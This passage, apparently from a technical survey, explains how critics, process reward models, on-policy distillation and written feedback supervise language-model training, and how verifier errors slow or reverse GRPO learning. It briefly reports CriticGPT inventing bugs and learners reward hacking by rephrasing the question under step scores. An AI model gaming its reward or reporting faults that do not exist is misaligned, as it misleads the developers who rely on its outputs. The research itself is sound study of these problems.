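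A good RewardBench result doesn't guarantee good training, as Skywork showed, but Yu and colleagues also tested selection directly by having Critic-RM choose the best of 16 answers to each question in MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Its choices scored higher than the ordinary reward model's.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that a verifier chooses better among long agent runs when it uses a finer scoring scale, evaluates each run several times and judges separate criteria. In *Critique to Verify* (2025), verifiers trained with reinforcement learning to criticise solutions beat a majority vote, which needs no supervisor, on most of the mathematics benchmarks tested.

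A system can also revise an answer several times and then choose among the versions. In a simulation by Xie and colleagues that started from 10% accuracy, strong critiques with a weak selector did better than a strong selector with no critiques.

### CriticGPT and invented bugs

Researchers first built critics to help people judge answers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model to read a question and an answer and write a critique pointing out errors. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI extended the idea in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained with human feedback to criticise code.

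For most of the critic's training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three tries, but didn't strictly enforce this. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the ratings to train the critic with RLHF. Because the contractors knew where a bug was, they could easily see which critiques had missed it.

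Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on errors that models had made naturally. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. The researchers attribute the difference mostly to the shorter reviews that people wrote, and they expect some people could still beat the model.

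CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real problems but also contained more invented ones, so the researchers added a search step to control the balance between the two. It samples 28 critiques, scores each with a reward model, adds a bonus for each passage the critique comments on, and picks the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus gives a longer critique.

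Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft were good at removing invented bugs. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer, and their critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working without help. In the terms used above, the person lowers f with little loss in d. However, the experiments don't measure f directly, because both main test sets contained only code with known bugs. They also measured the quality of the critiques, not of the programs that would result from following them.

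### Rewarding a critic for the revision

Xie's group developed CTRL, a method that trains a critic on whether its advice works. It starts with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, a coding model with 32 billion parameters. One copy writes and revises programs and is not trained. The other becomes the critic, and first learns from example critiques written by a model that was given the test results. In the next stage, the critic writes several critiques of the same program, the first copy revises the program once for each critique, and a critique earns a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, then updates the critic by comparing the rewards of these critiques. Once trained, the critic works without test results.

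These results are from CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. The last two columns are in percentage points of all answers, so 7.88 + 2.30 − 1.82 = 8.36.

| Source of the critique | Accuracy after one revision | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answers) | 7.88% | – | – |
| The learner itself | 8.36% | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Critic after fine-tuning only | 8.36% | 3.52 | 3.03 |
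| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73 | 0.85 |

Self-critique fixed some programs but broke nearly as many. GPT-4o's critiques fixed slightly more programs than the trained critic's did, and the trained critic left more programs correct overall only because its critiques broke far fewer.

Five rounds with the trained critic raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points to 16.24%, which the paper's abstract reports as a 106.1% relative improvement. If every round had corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rates as the first, accuracy would have reached about 22%. Later rounds presumably helped less because the easiest errors had already been corrected.

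Repeated criticism was riskier on MBPP+, a set of basic programming problems, as expected from the arithmetic. The learner started at 77.83% accuracy. Five rounds of self-critique lowered this to 76.03%, and five rounds with GPT-4o as critic lowered it to 74.60%. Five rounds with the trained critic raised it to 78.68%, slightly less than a single round had.

### Why Critique-RL trains detection first

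CTRL's reward depends only on the revised answer. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Critique-RL* that such rewards improve a critic's advice but leave the critic poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. They tried several versions on GSM8K with a learner and a critic that both started from Qwen2.5-3B.

In one version, the critic received a reward whenever the revised answer was right. It became too conservative, preserving right answers but correcting few wrong ones. In another, it received 1 when a wrong answer became right, 0.2 when a right answer stayed right, and nothing when the revised answer was wrong. It became too aggressive: more wrong answers were corrected, but more right answers became wrong. Each reward made the critic better at recognising either right or wrong answers and worse at recognising the other kind.

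This is unsurprising given how the critics are rewarded. When the first answer is right, a critic that recommends no change is likely to earn the reward even if it hasn't worked out that the answer is right. If repairing a wrong answer earns five times as much as preserving a right one, a critic can also gain by recommending changes to every answer. Neither reward directly measures whether the critic judged the answer correctly, and even good advice can spoil a right answer if the error it addresses doesn't exist.

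Critique-RL therefore begins with a stage in which the critic earns 1 for a correct verdict on the first answer and 0 otherwise. Only in the second stage does the quality of the advice count. The critic then maximises

$$r_{\text{refine}} + \beta_1 r_{\text{detect}} - \beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where r_refine is 1 if the revised answer is right, r_detect is 1 if the verdict is right, and the KL term penalises drift from the critic that came out of the first stage. Both stages need problems with known answers.

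The table gives the learner's accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter models, with the accuracy of the critic's verdicts in brackets. MATH contains competition problems, and AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra questions.

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% |
| Fine-tuned only | 51.8% (67.6%) | 78.8% (79.4%) | 59.5% (68.7%) |
| CTRL | 53.9% (71.4%) | 81.4% (83.4%) | 65.0% (71.7%) |
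| Critique-RL | 58.4% (85.2%) | 87.7% (90.4%) | 65.8% (78.1%) |

Training detection first seems to help, though less than the full comparison suggests. With the 3-billion-parameter models, skipping the first stage lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 47.6% on MATH and from 56.7% to 53.9% on AQuA. Keeping the first stage but dropping the detection reward and the KL term from the second lowered accuracy slightly more, to 47.3% and 53.5%. Rewarding detection in both stages therefore matters at least as much as training it first. Each stage lasted 500 steps, so the model that skipped the first stage may also have had only half the training.

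Stronger models gained less from a critic on familiar problems. A Critique-RL critic with 7 billion parameters raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 79.1% to 80.3%, and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's from 84.6% to 86.6%.

On TheoremQA, a test that covers mathematics, physics and finance, the reasoning model got 21.6% right alone and 30.4% with Critique-RL. It got 29.8% with a critic that had only been fine-tuned, even though that critic's verdicts were right just 24% of the time. A critic that approved every first answer would have been right about 22% of the time. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from the second attempt itself and not from anything the critic detected. Comparing only with first answers can't separate these two effects, so experiments on critique also need a control in which the model tries again without a critique.

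### Does the critic need to be a separate model?

Tayal and colleagues report that replacing self-critique with a separately trained critic improves reasoning. They add that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the learner, and that a model can't use its own feedback to supply knowledge it lacks. These are good reasons to expect a dedicated critic to do better than plain self-critique, and the trained critics above usually do. But a dedicated critic differs from self-critique in several ways, and being a separate model may matter least.

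CTRL's critic began as a copy of the learner. Fine-tuning made it a separate model, but the score with its feedback was 8.36%, no better than with self-critique. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 11.76%. The untrained learner reached the same score by criticising its own programs when it could see the test results, which the trained critic could not. With the test results but no critique, the learner reached only 8.97%.

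Xi's group made the closest comparison between a separate critic and a model trained to correct itself. They trained the self-correcting model with SCoRe, a reinforcement learning method, using the same reasoning, critique and revision data as their own method, Critique-RL. Starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model, SCoRe reached 56.5% on MATH and Critique-RL 58.4%, compared with 45.7% for the learner without a critic. By this measure, self-correction training gives about 85% of the gain from a separate critic. The comparison isn't quite even, since SCoRe also trains the learner's own reasoning, whereas Critique-RL leaves the learner frozen. Even so, Critique-RL judged answers correctly 85.2% of the time, against 72.5% for SCoRe.

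A separate critic can help several learners, though not equally well. Xie's group tested their trained critic with GPT-4o as the learner. On CodeContests, one round of the critic's feedback raised accuracy from 20.6% to 23.0%, while GPT-4o's own critiques raised it only to 21.0%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent programming problems, GPT-4o did better with its own critiques (34.8%) than with the trained critic's (33.4%), and best with critiques from an untrained Qwen2.5-Coder (35.4%). Adding more critics doesn't reliably help either, since debates among several models don't consistently beat simpler methods that use one, according to Tayal's survey.

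The extra calls also take more computation. One round of critique produces an answer, a critique and a revision, so a fair comparison is a majority vote over three answers. Xi's group ran that comparison on MATH with a learner they had trained directly by reinforcement learning. It scored 49.8% with one answer, 52.4% with a vote over three and 56.8% with a vote over twelve, while one round with Critique-RL scored 58.4%. On that test, a trained critic was a better use of computing time during answering than voting, though the critic had to be trained first.

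### Critiques as training material

Developers can make the benefit of a revision last by training the learner on the task, the critique and the revised answer together, as Tayal and colleagues describe. Critique-GRPO, a method from 2025, brings critiques into reinforcement learning by training the learner on its revisions as well as its first attempts.

A critique can make a problem useful for training even when every rollout fails. If four rollouts fail and a critique then leads to one correct revision, which joins the group, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The revision gets an advantage of +2 and each failed rollout gets −0.5. With the revision, the problem produces an update that four failures alone would not, and the learner may need fewer rollouts to solve it unaided. But if the checker accepts an incorrect revision, that revision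 also gets +2, and the learner trains most strongly on a wrong answer.

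## Does more detailed feedback make a model learn faster?

A critique can make four failed rollouts useful because it carries more information than four rewards of zero. An accept-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit, and only when acceptance and rejection are equally likely. If the learner succeeds on 1% of its attempts, the average verdict carries 0.08 bits. A solution to a hard problem can be thousands of tokens long, and researchers call working out which of them caused a failure *credit assignment*. Basic GRPO assigns a single advantage to the whole rollout, so it needs many rollouts to separate good steps from bad ones.

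More detailed feedback can be a score for each step, a score for each token, or a comment in words. In at least one experiment each, these have made models learn several times faster than accept-or-reject rewards. But the experiments measure speed in different units, and most don't count all the resources the supervisor uses.

### Scores for each step

A *process reward model* scores every step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished solution. Lightman and colleagues trained a well-known early process reward model in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), using human judgments of individual steps. Such judgments are expensive, so later researchers scored steps automatically, by having a model complete a partial solution many times and counting how often it reached the right answer. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reported that automatic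 step scores improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%.

They argued that these scores measured the wrong thing. Suppose one half-finished solution has a 60% chance of success, and its next step lowers the chance to 55%. Another has a 10% chance, and its next step raises the chance to 30%. Scoring steps by the chance of success favours the first step, although it did harm. Setlur and colleagues reward *progress* instead:

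$$A^\mu(s_h,a_h)=Q^\mu(s_h,a_h)-Q^\mu(s_{h-1},a_{h-1})$$

Q^μ is the probability that a model μ reaches the right answer after taking step a from the partial solution s. The harmful step gets −0.05 and the helpful one +0.20.

The model μ, which completes the partial solutions, is called the *prover*. Using the learner as its own prover gives the same expected update as rewarding only the final answer. A very strong prover can succeed from almost any partial solution and a very weak one from almost none, so with either one, measured progress is close to zero at most steps.

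A best-of-K version of the learner shows the effect. It writes K completions and succeeds if at least one is right, so its chance of success is 1 − (1 − Q)^K. For the step that raises the learner's own chance from 10% to 30%, this gives:

| K | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 34% | 76% | 0.42 |
| 32 | 97% | 100% | 0.03 |

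When Setlur and colleagues used progress scores to guide a search for solutions, K = 4 worked better than either 2 or 32.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers trained a *process advantage verifier* to predict progress from the text of a solution, and added its prediction to the reward for the final answer. They tested this on competition mathematics, using Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters as learners. Not counting the verifier's training, learners given the combined reward needed five to six times fewer training iterations to reach the same accuracy as learners rewarded only for the final answer, and their final accuracy was more than 7% higher. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both learners, although both soon outperformed it.

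The higher final accuracy probably comes from exploration. Unlike an outcome reward, a progress reward can reinforce a good step even when the solution fails. After training on outcome rewards alone, the smaller learner did worse than an earlier, fine-tuned version of itself when each had 64 or more attempts at a problem and needed only one success. The same learner trained with progress rewards stayed more than 7% ahead of the outcome-only learner for every number of attempts up to 128.

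Estimates of progress are noisy, though. The researchers completed each partial solution 20 times. If the true chance of success is 50%, an estimate from 20 completions has a standard error of 11 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 16 points. Many useful steps must change the chance by less than that. Training a verifier on many estimates averages out some of the noise, but Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier's remaining errors limit the method. In a toy task where they could calculate progress almost exactly, the saving was tenfold. Step scores can also mislead a learner. When the researchers rewarded the chance of success under a strong prover, learners ended up merely rephrasing the question, which is a form of reward hacking.

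### Scores for each token

In *on-policy distillation*, a teacher model scores every token of text that the learner has written. The learner minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

where π_T is the teacher and y_{<t} is the text before token t. This is the KL penalty for drift with the teacher in place of the reference model. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a report that the AI company published in October 2025, therefore describes the method as a one-line change to reinforcement learning software that already includes such a penalty.

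The advantage of each token is log π_T − log π_θ, which is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the learner does. Suppose the learner has to work out 5 − (2 − 4) and writes "5 − 2 − 4 = −1", forgetting to change a sign. Treating each piece as one token, the scores might be:

| Token | Learner's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage from the teacher | Advantage from a rejection |
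|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 − 2 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 | −1 |
| − 4 | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 | −1 |
| = −1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.12 | −1 |

The last column assumes GRPO with half the group succeeding. The teacher penalises the sign error but gives the wrong final answer a small bonus, because −1 does follow from 5 − 2 − 4. Thinking Machines Lab observed something similar in a real case, where a learner treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalised the phrases that began this reasoning but not the wrong answer it led to.

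Scores from single tokens are noisy. Suppose the only alternative to "− 4" is "+ 4", to which the learner gives a probability of 0.40 and the teacher 0.97. Writing "+ 4" would then score +0.89, but the average over the two choices, weighted by the learner's probabilities, is −1.44. That average is the exact KL divergence at that position with its sign reversed. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, describe two ways to reduce this noise. One computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary, which takes much more memory, and the other computes it over only the learner's most probable tokens.

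A simpler way to use a teacher is to fine-tune the learner on text the teacher has written. But then the learner practises only on partial solutions that the teacher would produce. Once it makes a mistake the teacher never makes, it has to continue from a kind of text it hasn't trained on, which makes another mistake more likely. *Lecture 7* of Lambert's course on training language models gives a result from imitation learning. If a learner has an error rate of ε per step on the teacher's text, its total loss over L steps of its own text can grow as εL². If the teacher corrects the learner on its own text, the loss grows only as εL. With ε = 0.001 and L = 1,000, the first bound is 1,000 errors, or one at every step, and the second is a single error. Lambert presents this as an analogy for language models, because their losses aren't simple counts of right and wrong steps.

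The two methods also minimise the KL divergence in opposite directions. Copying penalises the learner for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write, so the learner has to cover all of it. On-policy distillation penalises the learner only for writing text to which the teacher gives low probability, so the learner can settle on one of the teacher's approaches. But with this method the learner can't get a score for a token it never writes, so Thinking Machines Lab generally starts from models that already have some training in the subject.

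### What the compute savings compare

The largest published comparison comes from the Qwen3 technical report (2025) by Alibaba's Qwen team, which Thinking Machines Lab quotes. Reinforcement learning raised a model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation raised it from the same starting score to 74.4% in 1,800, about a tenth as many GPU hours. The comparison assumes that the teacher model is already available.

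Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar experiment. After fine-tuning on 400,000 examples, its learner, Qwen3-8B-Base, scored 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%, using roughly 77,000 problems with four attempts at each. The lab estimated that further fine-tuning would need a total of 2 million examples to reach the same score. The size of the saving in compute depends on what goes into each side of the comparison:

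| Saving | Cost of further fine-tuning | Cost of on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 9× | Learner's training, with the teacher's text available free | Learner's training and the teacher's scoring |
| 18× | The same | The same, with scoring spread across GPUs and so nearly free in GPU hours |
| 30× | Learner's training and the writing of the teacher's text | Learner's training and the teacher's scoring |

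The lab extrapolated the score for fine-tuning on 2 million examples from a trend instead of running it, and it acknowledges that the trend might not hold. The published compute figures also appear to cover only the improvement from 60% to 70%. Including the first 400,000 examples, which both methods need, reduces the 30-fold saving to about 4.4-fold and the 9-fold saving to about 3.4-fold. None of these figures includes the compute used to train the teacher.

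A second experiment compared distillation with reinforcement learning. The lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy matched its teacher's AIME score in under 10 steps. Distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute in total because it needed fewer steps and also worked with shorter texts and smaller batches. Training on a single problem for 20 steps, with 256 attempts per step, brought the copy close to the teacher.

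The saving again excludes the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab's explanation for the result is that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, while distillation passes on one that already exists. If so, the experiment shows how quickly a model can learn a known skill from dense scores, but not how quickly it could discover a new one.

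### When a stronger teacher doesn't help

In distillation, the learner is trained to imitate the teacher, including its mistakes and sometimes traits unrelated to the task. Li and colleagues found that a better teacher often does not produce a better learner.

In one experiment, a base model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained with each of two 4-billion-parameter teachers, which had broadly similar scores in mathematics. One teacher was a base model that had been through reinforcement learning, and the other was Qwen's own general-purpose version. The learner did consistently better with the first teacher. At the start of training, the learner's most probable next tokens overlapped more with that teacher's than with the other's. The overlap later became similar for both teachers, but the difference in accuracy remained.

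In other experiments, a larger model from the learner's own family and training pipeline taught it little. The same larger model taught it much more after further reinforcement learning, and the learner also closed a larger share of the gap between them. Li and colleagues conclude that a higher score doesn't guarantee a teacher has anything new to pass on.

Their most surprising result came from JustRL-1.5B, a small model that had improved through reinforcement learning. When they used its own earlier version as the teacher, it lost almost all of that improvement, as one might expect. It fell to about the same level when they used a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B.

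The pull towards the teacher can also be useful. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat, which raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. After distillation from the original Qwen3-8B, instruction-following recovered to 83% and the score on company questions rose to 41%. In both experiments the learner moved towards the teacher's habits, which were better than its own in this experiment but worse in the other. The teacher's benchmark score wasn't a reliable guide to whether its habits would be better or worse than the learner's.

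Li and colleagues recovered some failing runs by first fine-tuning the learner on the teacher's text, or by using problems from the teacher's training. They report that the teacher's scores become less reliable further into a long answer, and that training becomes unstable there first. This matters for agents because their rollouts can be very long.

Concentrating on one of the teacher's approaches can also make the learner's answers less varied. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* adds a term in the copying direction wherever the teacher is uncertain about the next token. For a 4-billion-parameter learner, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by about 5 percentage points. Lambert points out that the method also requires the teacher and learner to divide text into the same tokens, which is partly why it has spread mainly within developers'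 own model families.

### Feedback in words

Developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to use as a teacher. One alternative is to give the learner a hint and use the hinted version as its teacher. Lambert describes how Cursor, which makes coding tools, trained its model Composer 2.5 this way. A judge reads the learner's rollouts and looks for common bugs. When it finds one, it inserts a hint, and Cursor trains the learner to write, without the hint, what it would have written with it.

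Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, developed a general version called SDPO. In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes one. The user then adds "Don't include n." SDPO doesn't ask for a new answer. It gives the model the question and the comment, and measures how probable each token of the old answer is now. The advantage of a token is

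$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where f is the feedback. In the example, the penalty falls mainly on the tokens that set the end of the range.

Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% on 131 recent programming problems when trained with SDPO, compared with 41.2% with GRPO. The feedback for SDPO consisted of error messages, failed tests and, where available, a successful solution from the same group of rollouts. SDPO passed GRPO's final score after a quarter as many rollouts. That comparison leaves out the time the model spends rereading each rollout to score it, but reading is much faster than writing and added relatively little time per step.

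The experiment also suggests that both the content of the feedback and the number of scores contribute to the speed-up. When the researchers averaged SDPO's token scores into a single number for each rollout, it still beat GRPO. Scoring individual tokens improved the results further, and scoring 100 possible tokens at each position improved them most.

Hübotter and colleagues also tried SDPO on science questions and tool use, where the learner received no comments and had only successful rollouts to compare with failed ones. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6% after five hours of training on the same hardware. These times include the rescoring. The results varied a lot between subjects:

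| Learner and subject | Method | After 1 hour | After 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, chemistry | GRPO | 39.7% | 56.7% |
| | GRPO, one update per batch | 51.4% | 57.5% |
| | SDPO | 68.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, biology | GRPO | 35.1% | 59.9% |
| | GRPO, one update per batch | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| | SDPO | 50.6% | 56.8% |

In chemistry, SDPO matched GRPO's five-hour score in 50 minutes. But this is the most favourable of ten comparisons, and SDPO's average lead in the other nine is only about one point. In biology, SDPO was far ahead after an hour but behind after five. Most of its early lead disappears against the version of GRPO that also makes one update per batch, so SDPO's richer feedback probably contributed little to that lead.

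Feedback in words helps only if the model can interpret it. SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with the size of the learner, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Tayal and colleagues note that a model can receive an accurate error message and still misidentify the cause. The content of the feedback also matters. After 60 training steps on the programming problems, SDPO reached 39.9% with error messages and test results alone, 42.6% with successful solutions alone and 48.3% with both. If the only feedback is that an answer is wrong, and no other rollout has succeeded, the model has almost nothing to learn from.

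When the environment returns useful comments, the learner can start improving before its first success. On programming problems that the original model solved in fewer than 3% of sets of 64 attempts, SDPO found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) uses a related method. The model reads feedback on its first attempt, writes a second, and then learns to produce answers like the second on its first try. This gives the model a complete corrected answer to train on, but requires it to generate twice as much text.

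A developer can also use comments to improve a model's prompt without changing its parameters. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) runs a system on a few tasks and collects its reasoning, error messages and scores. A language model reads these records, works out which instructions led to failures and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the same tasks, GEPA adds it to a pool and tests it on a larger set of tasks. It then picks the next prompt to edit from those with the best score so far on at least one task, so that it doesn't keep refining a single idea.

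One system had to answer questions that require two document searches. Its original prompt for the second search was a one-line request for a query. GEPA expanded this into a page of advice on finding what the first search had missed. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

Across six tasks with Qwen3-8B, GEPA, which rewrites the prompt, beat GRPO, which updates the model's weights, by 6% on average and by up to 20%. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts and GEPA up to 35 times fewer, which would be about 700. A rewritten instruction can change the system's behaviour on every similar task at once, whereas a weight update makes only a small adjustment. But a prompt can only draw on abilities the model already has, so the results may differ on tasks that require new ones.

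### When the supervisor pays for itself

Building a supervisor takes computation, so it reduces the total only if it is used in enough training runs. To train their verifier, Setlur and colleagues collected more than 300,000 partial solutions for each base model and completed each one 20 times, for a total of about 6 million completions. Reinforcement learning for the smaller learner took 10,000 iterations with a batch size of 32. If each batch contained 32 solutions, the run used 320,000, and a sixfold reduction would save about 267,000. The verifier would then have to be used in about 22 runs to make up for the sampling needed to train it. The number may be closer to half that, since a completion is shorter than a full solution, but neither figure includes the computation needed to train the verifier and run it on every step.

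"Six times more efficient" describes only the learner's training, so a developer who builds a verifier for a single run will probably use more compute in total. The verifier can still be worth building, because its learners also finished at a higher accuracy.

When distillation uses a teacher trained by reinforcement learning, F is one full training run, and each learner needs 1–2% as much training. With two or more learners, this takes less training in total than running reinforcement learning on each one. According to Lambert, some developers instead train several expert models and distil them all into one. Every expert needs its own training run, so the benefit comes mainly from letting separate teams work at the same time.

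Methods that use written feedback may cost almost nothing to build, but they can add running costs that a count of rollouts leaves out. For example, *MulFeRL* (2026) tested a version of SDPO in which GPT-4o commented on the learner's responses. A method like this can use the same number of rollouts as another method but cost more to run, because a large outside model has to read them. GEPA defines a rollout as one run of the system plus its evaluation, so its count excludes calls to the model that rewrites the prompts. Those calls probably add little, because GEPA makes one for each new prompt rather than one for each rollout. The longer prompt is a more lasting expense, since the system has to process it every time it runs.

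## What do a supervisor's errors cost when the learner cannot exploit them?

A learner usually still improves when its supervisor makes random mistakes, but it improves more slowly. Learning reverses only if the supervisor accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. That conclusion comes from a simplified model of training, and it fits the random errors that researchers inject in experiments better than the mistakes of real supervisors. Errors that the learner can exploit are a separate problem and do far more damage.

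### Why the sign of J matters

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO with a verifier whose errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Youden's J for this verifier is the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts (TPR − FPR).

If a share p of the learner's answers is wrong, the verifier accepts a share q = TPR − Jp of them all. A reward that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of σ = √(q(1−q)). GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by σ, so right answers get an average advantage of (TPR − q)/σ and wrong ones get (FPR − q)/σ. The gap between them is

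$$\frac{\text{TPR}-q}{\sigma}-\frac{\text{FPR}-q}{\sigma}=\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

and the share of wrong answers changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. One factor of p(1−p) appears because an update needs both right and wrong answers to compare. The other appears because a probability close to 0 or 1 hardly moves when the parameters change.

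Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether accuracy rises or falls. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear. If J is zero, the updates have no consistent direction and accuracy only drifts. If J is negative, wrong answers eventually replace the correct ones. A verifier can be accurate and still have a J of zero. For example, if 95% of the learner's answers are correct, a verifier that accepts every answer is right 95% of the time, but its feedback gives the learner no information about which answers are correct.

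A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.6. When half the answers are wrong, q is 0.6 and σ is 0.49. The gap is 1.22, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier, so learning runs at about 61% of the speed it would with a perfect verifier. The loss of speed is larger when nearly all the answers are wrong or nearly all are right.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Gap, perfect verifier | Gap, J = 0.6 | Relative speed |
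|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.25 | 38% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.22 | 61% |
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.64 | 49% |
| 1% | 10.05 | 1.95 | 19% |

By the equation, a learner with this verifier needs about 1.7 times as many steps as it would with a perfect one to get from 50% to 90% accuracy, and about three times as many to get to 99%. The gap widens because this verifier still rejects a tenth of the right answers when few wrong ones are left, whereas a perfect verifier rejects only the wrong ones. Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb that a J of 0.5 doubles the number of steps is accurate near the midpoint but too optimistic late in training. They also show that, late in a run with a perfect verifier, doubling the training time cuts the remaining error to a quarter. If the verifier has any false negatives, doubling the time only halves the error.

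### Lower end points

According to the equation, the learner eventually reaches the same accuracy for any J above zero, provided that the supervisor's errors don't depend on an answer's content, training has no KL penalty, and training can continue indefinitely. The learner must also get some answers right at the start, because otherwise there are no correct answers to reinforce.

With a KL penalty, training settles where the pull towards the starting model equals the push from the reward, which is weaker when J is smaller. Suppose the starting model is right half the time, and the penalty is set so that training with a perfect verifier would raise its accuracy to 85%. With the penalty added to the equation, the verifier with J = 0.6 raises accuracy to only about 77%, however long training lasts.

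El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), also prove that random errors lead to a strictly worse policy. In their experiments, as Gupta and Joshi report, flipping rewards at random lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. These runs had a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, so the losses don't contradict Rad's result. They also left out *clipping*, a standard safeguard that cancels an update once a token's probability has moved too far from its value when the learner wrote the rollout. Restoring clipping in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points, so some of the loss may come from the training set-up.

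### Flipping verdicts one at a time

Rad's group tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. They ran every program against its tests, then flipped some of the results at random to stand in for the mistakes a supervising model would make. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. The learner started at 12.8% accuracy on 594 validation problems.

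| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction changes at J = 0, as predicted. Training stopped while the noisy runs were still well behind, so it is unknown whether they would eventually have caught up, and the researchers take no position. The collapse at J = −0.1 is also much faster than expected for such a small J. The researchers think failing learners may have written longer answers that exceeded the length limit, which the software scored as zero. That would add false negatives and lower J further.

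In the two runs with J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues say this supports their result about late training, but that result favours verifiers with no false negatives. A better explanation is the σ in the equation. This learner was nearly always wrong at the start, so a verifier that accepted no wrong programs would rarely accept anything, and each acceptance would carry a large advantage. At 12.8% accuracy, the gap in average advantage between right and wrong programs is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. Many groups of eight would contain no accepted program, and allowing for that brings the figures closer, to roughly 0.75 and 0.60. This rough check treats every problem as equally hard, but it still favours false negatives. For a learner that was already right most of the time, the same reasoning would favour false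 positives.

### Flipping verdicts for a whole group

Real checkers often make errors in clusters. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a checker's failures were correlated across eight answers to the same question. The correlation was 0.53, where 1 means the failures always occur together, though the question's difficulty may explain part of it.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared clustered errors with scattered ones. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python problems, with 16 rollouts and three tests for each problem, and rewarded each rollout for the share of tests it passed. They then measured that share on 90 other problems using the correct test results. The untrained model scored 48.7%. All the noisy runs below had a 10% error rate.

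| What each error reversed | Runs | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| Every result in a group | 6 | 89.1% | 88.3% |
| One test, for every program in a group | 2 | 89.3% | 88.1% |
| Every test, for one program | 2 | 86.4% | 86.3% |
| One test, for one program | 2 | 85.4% | 85.2% |

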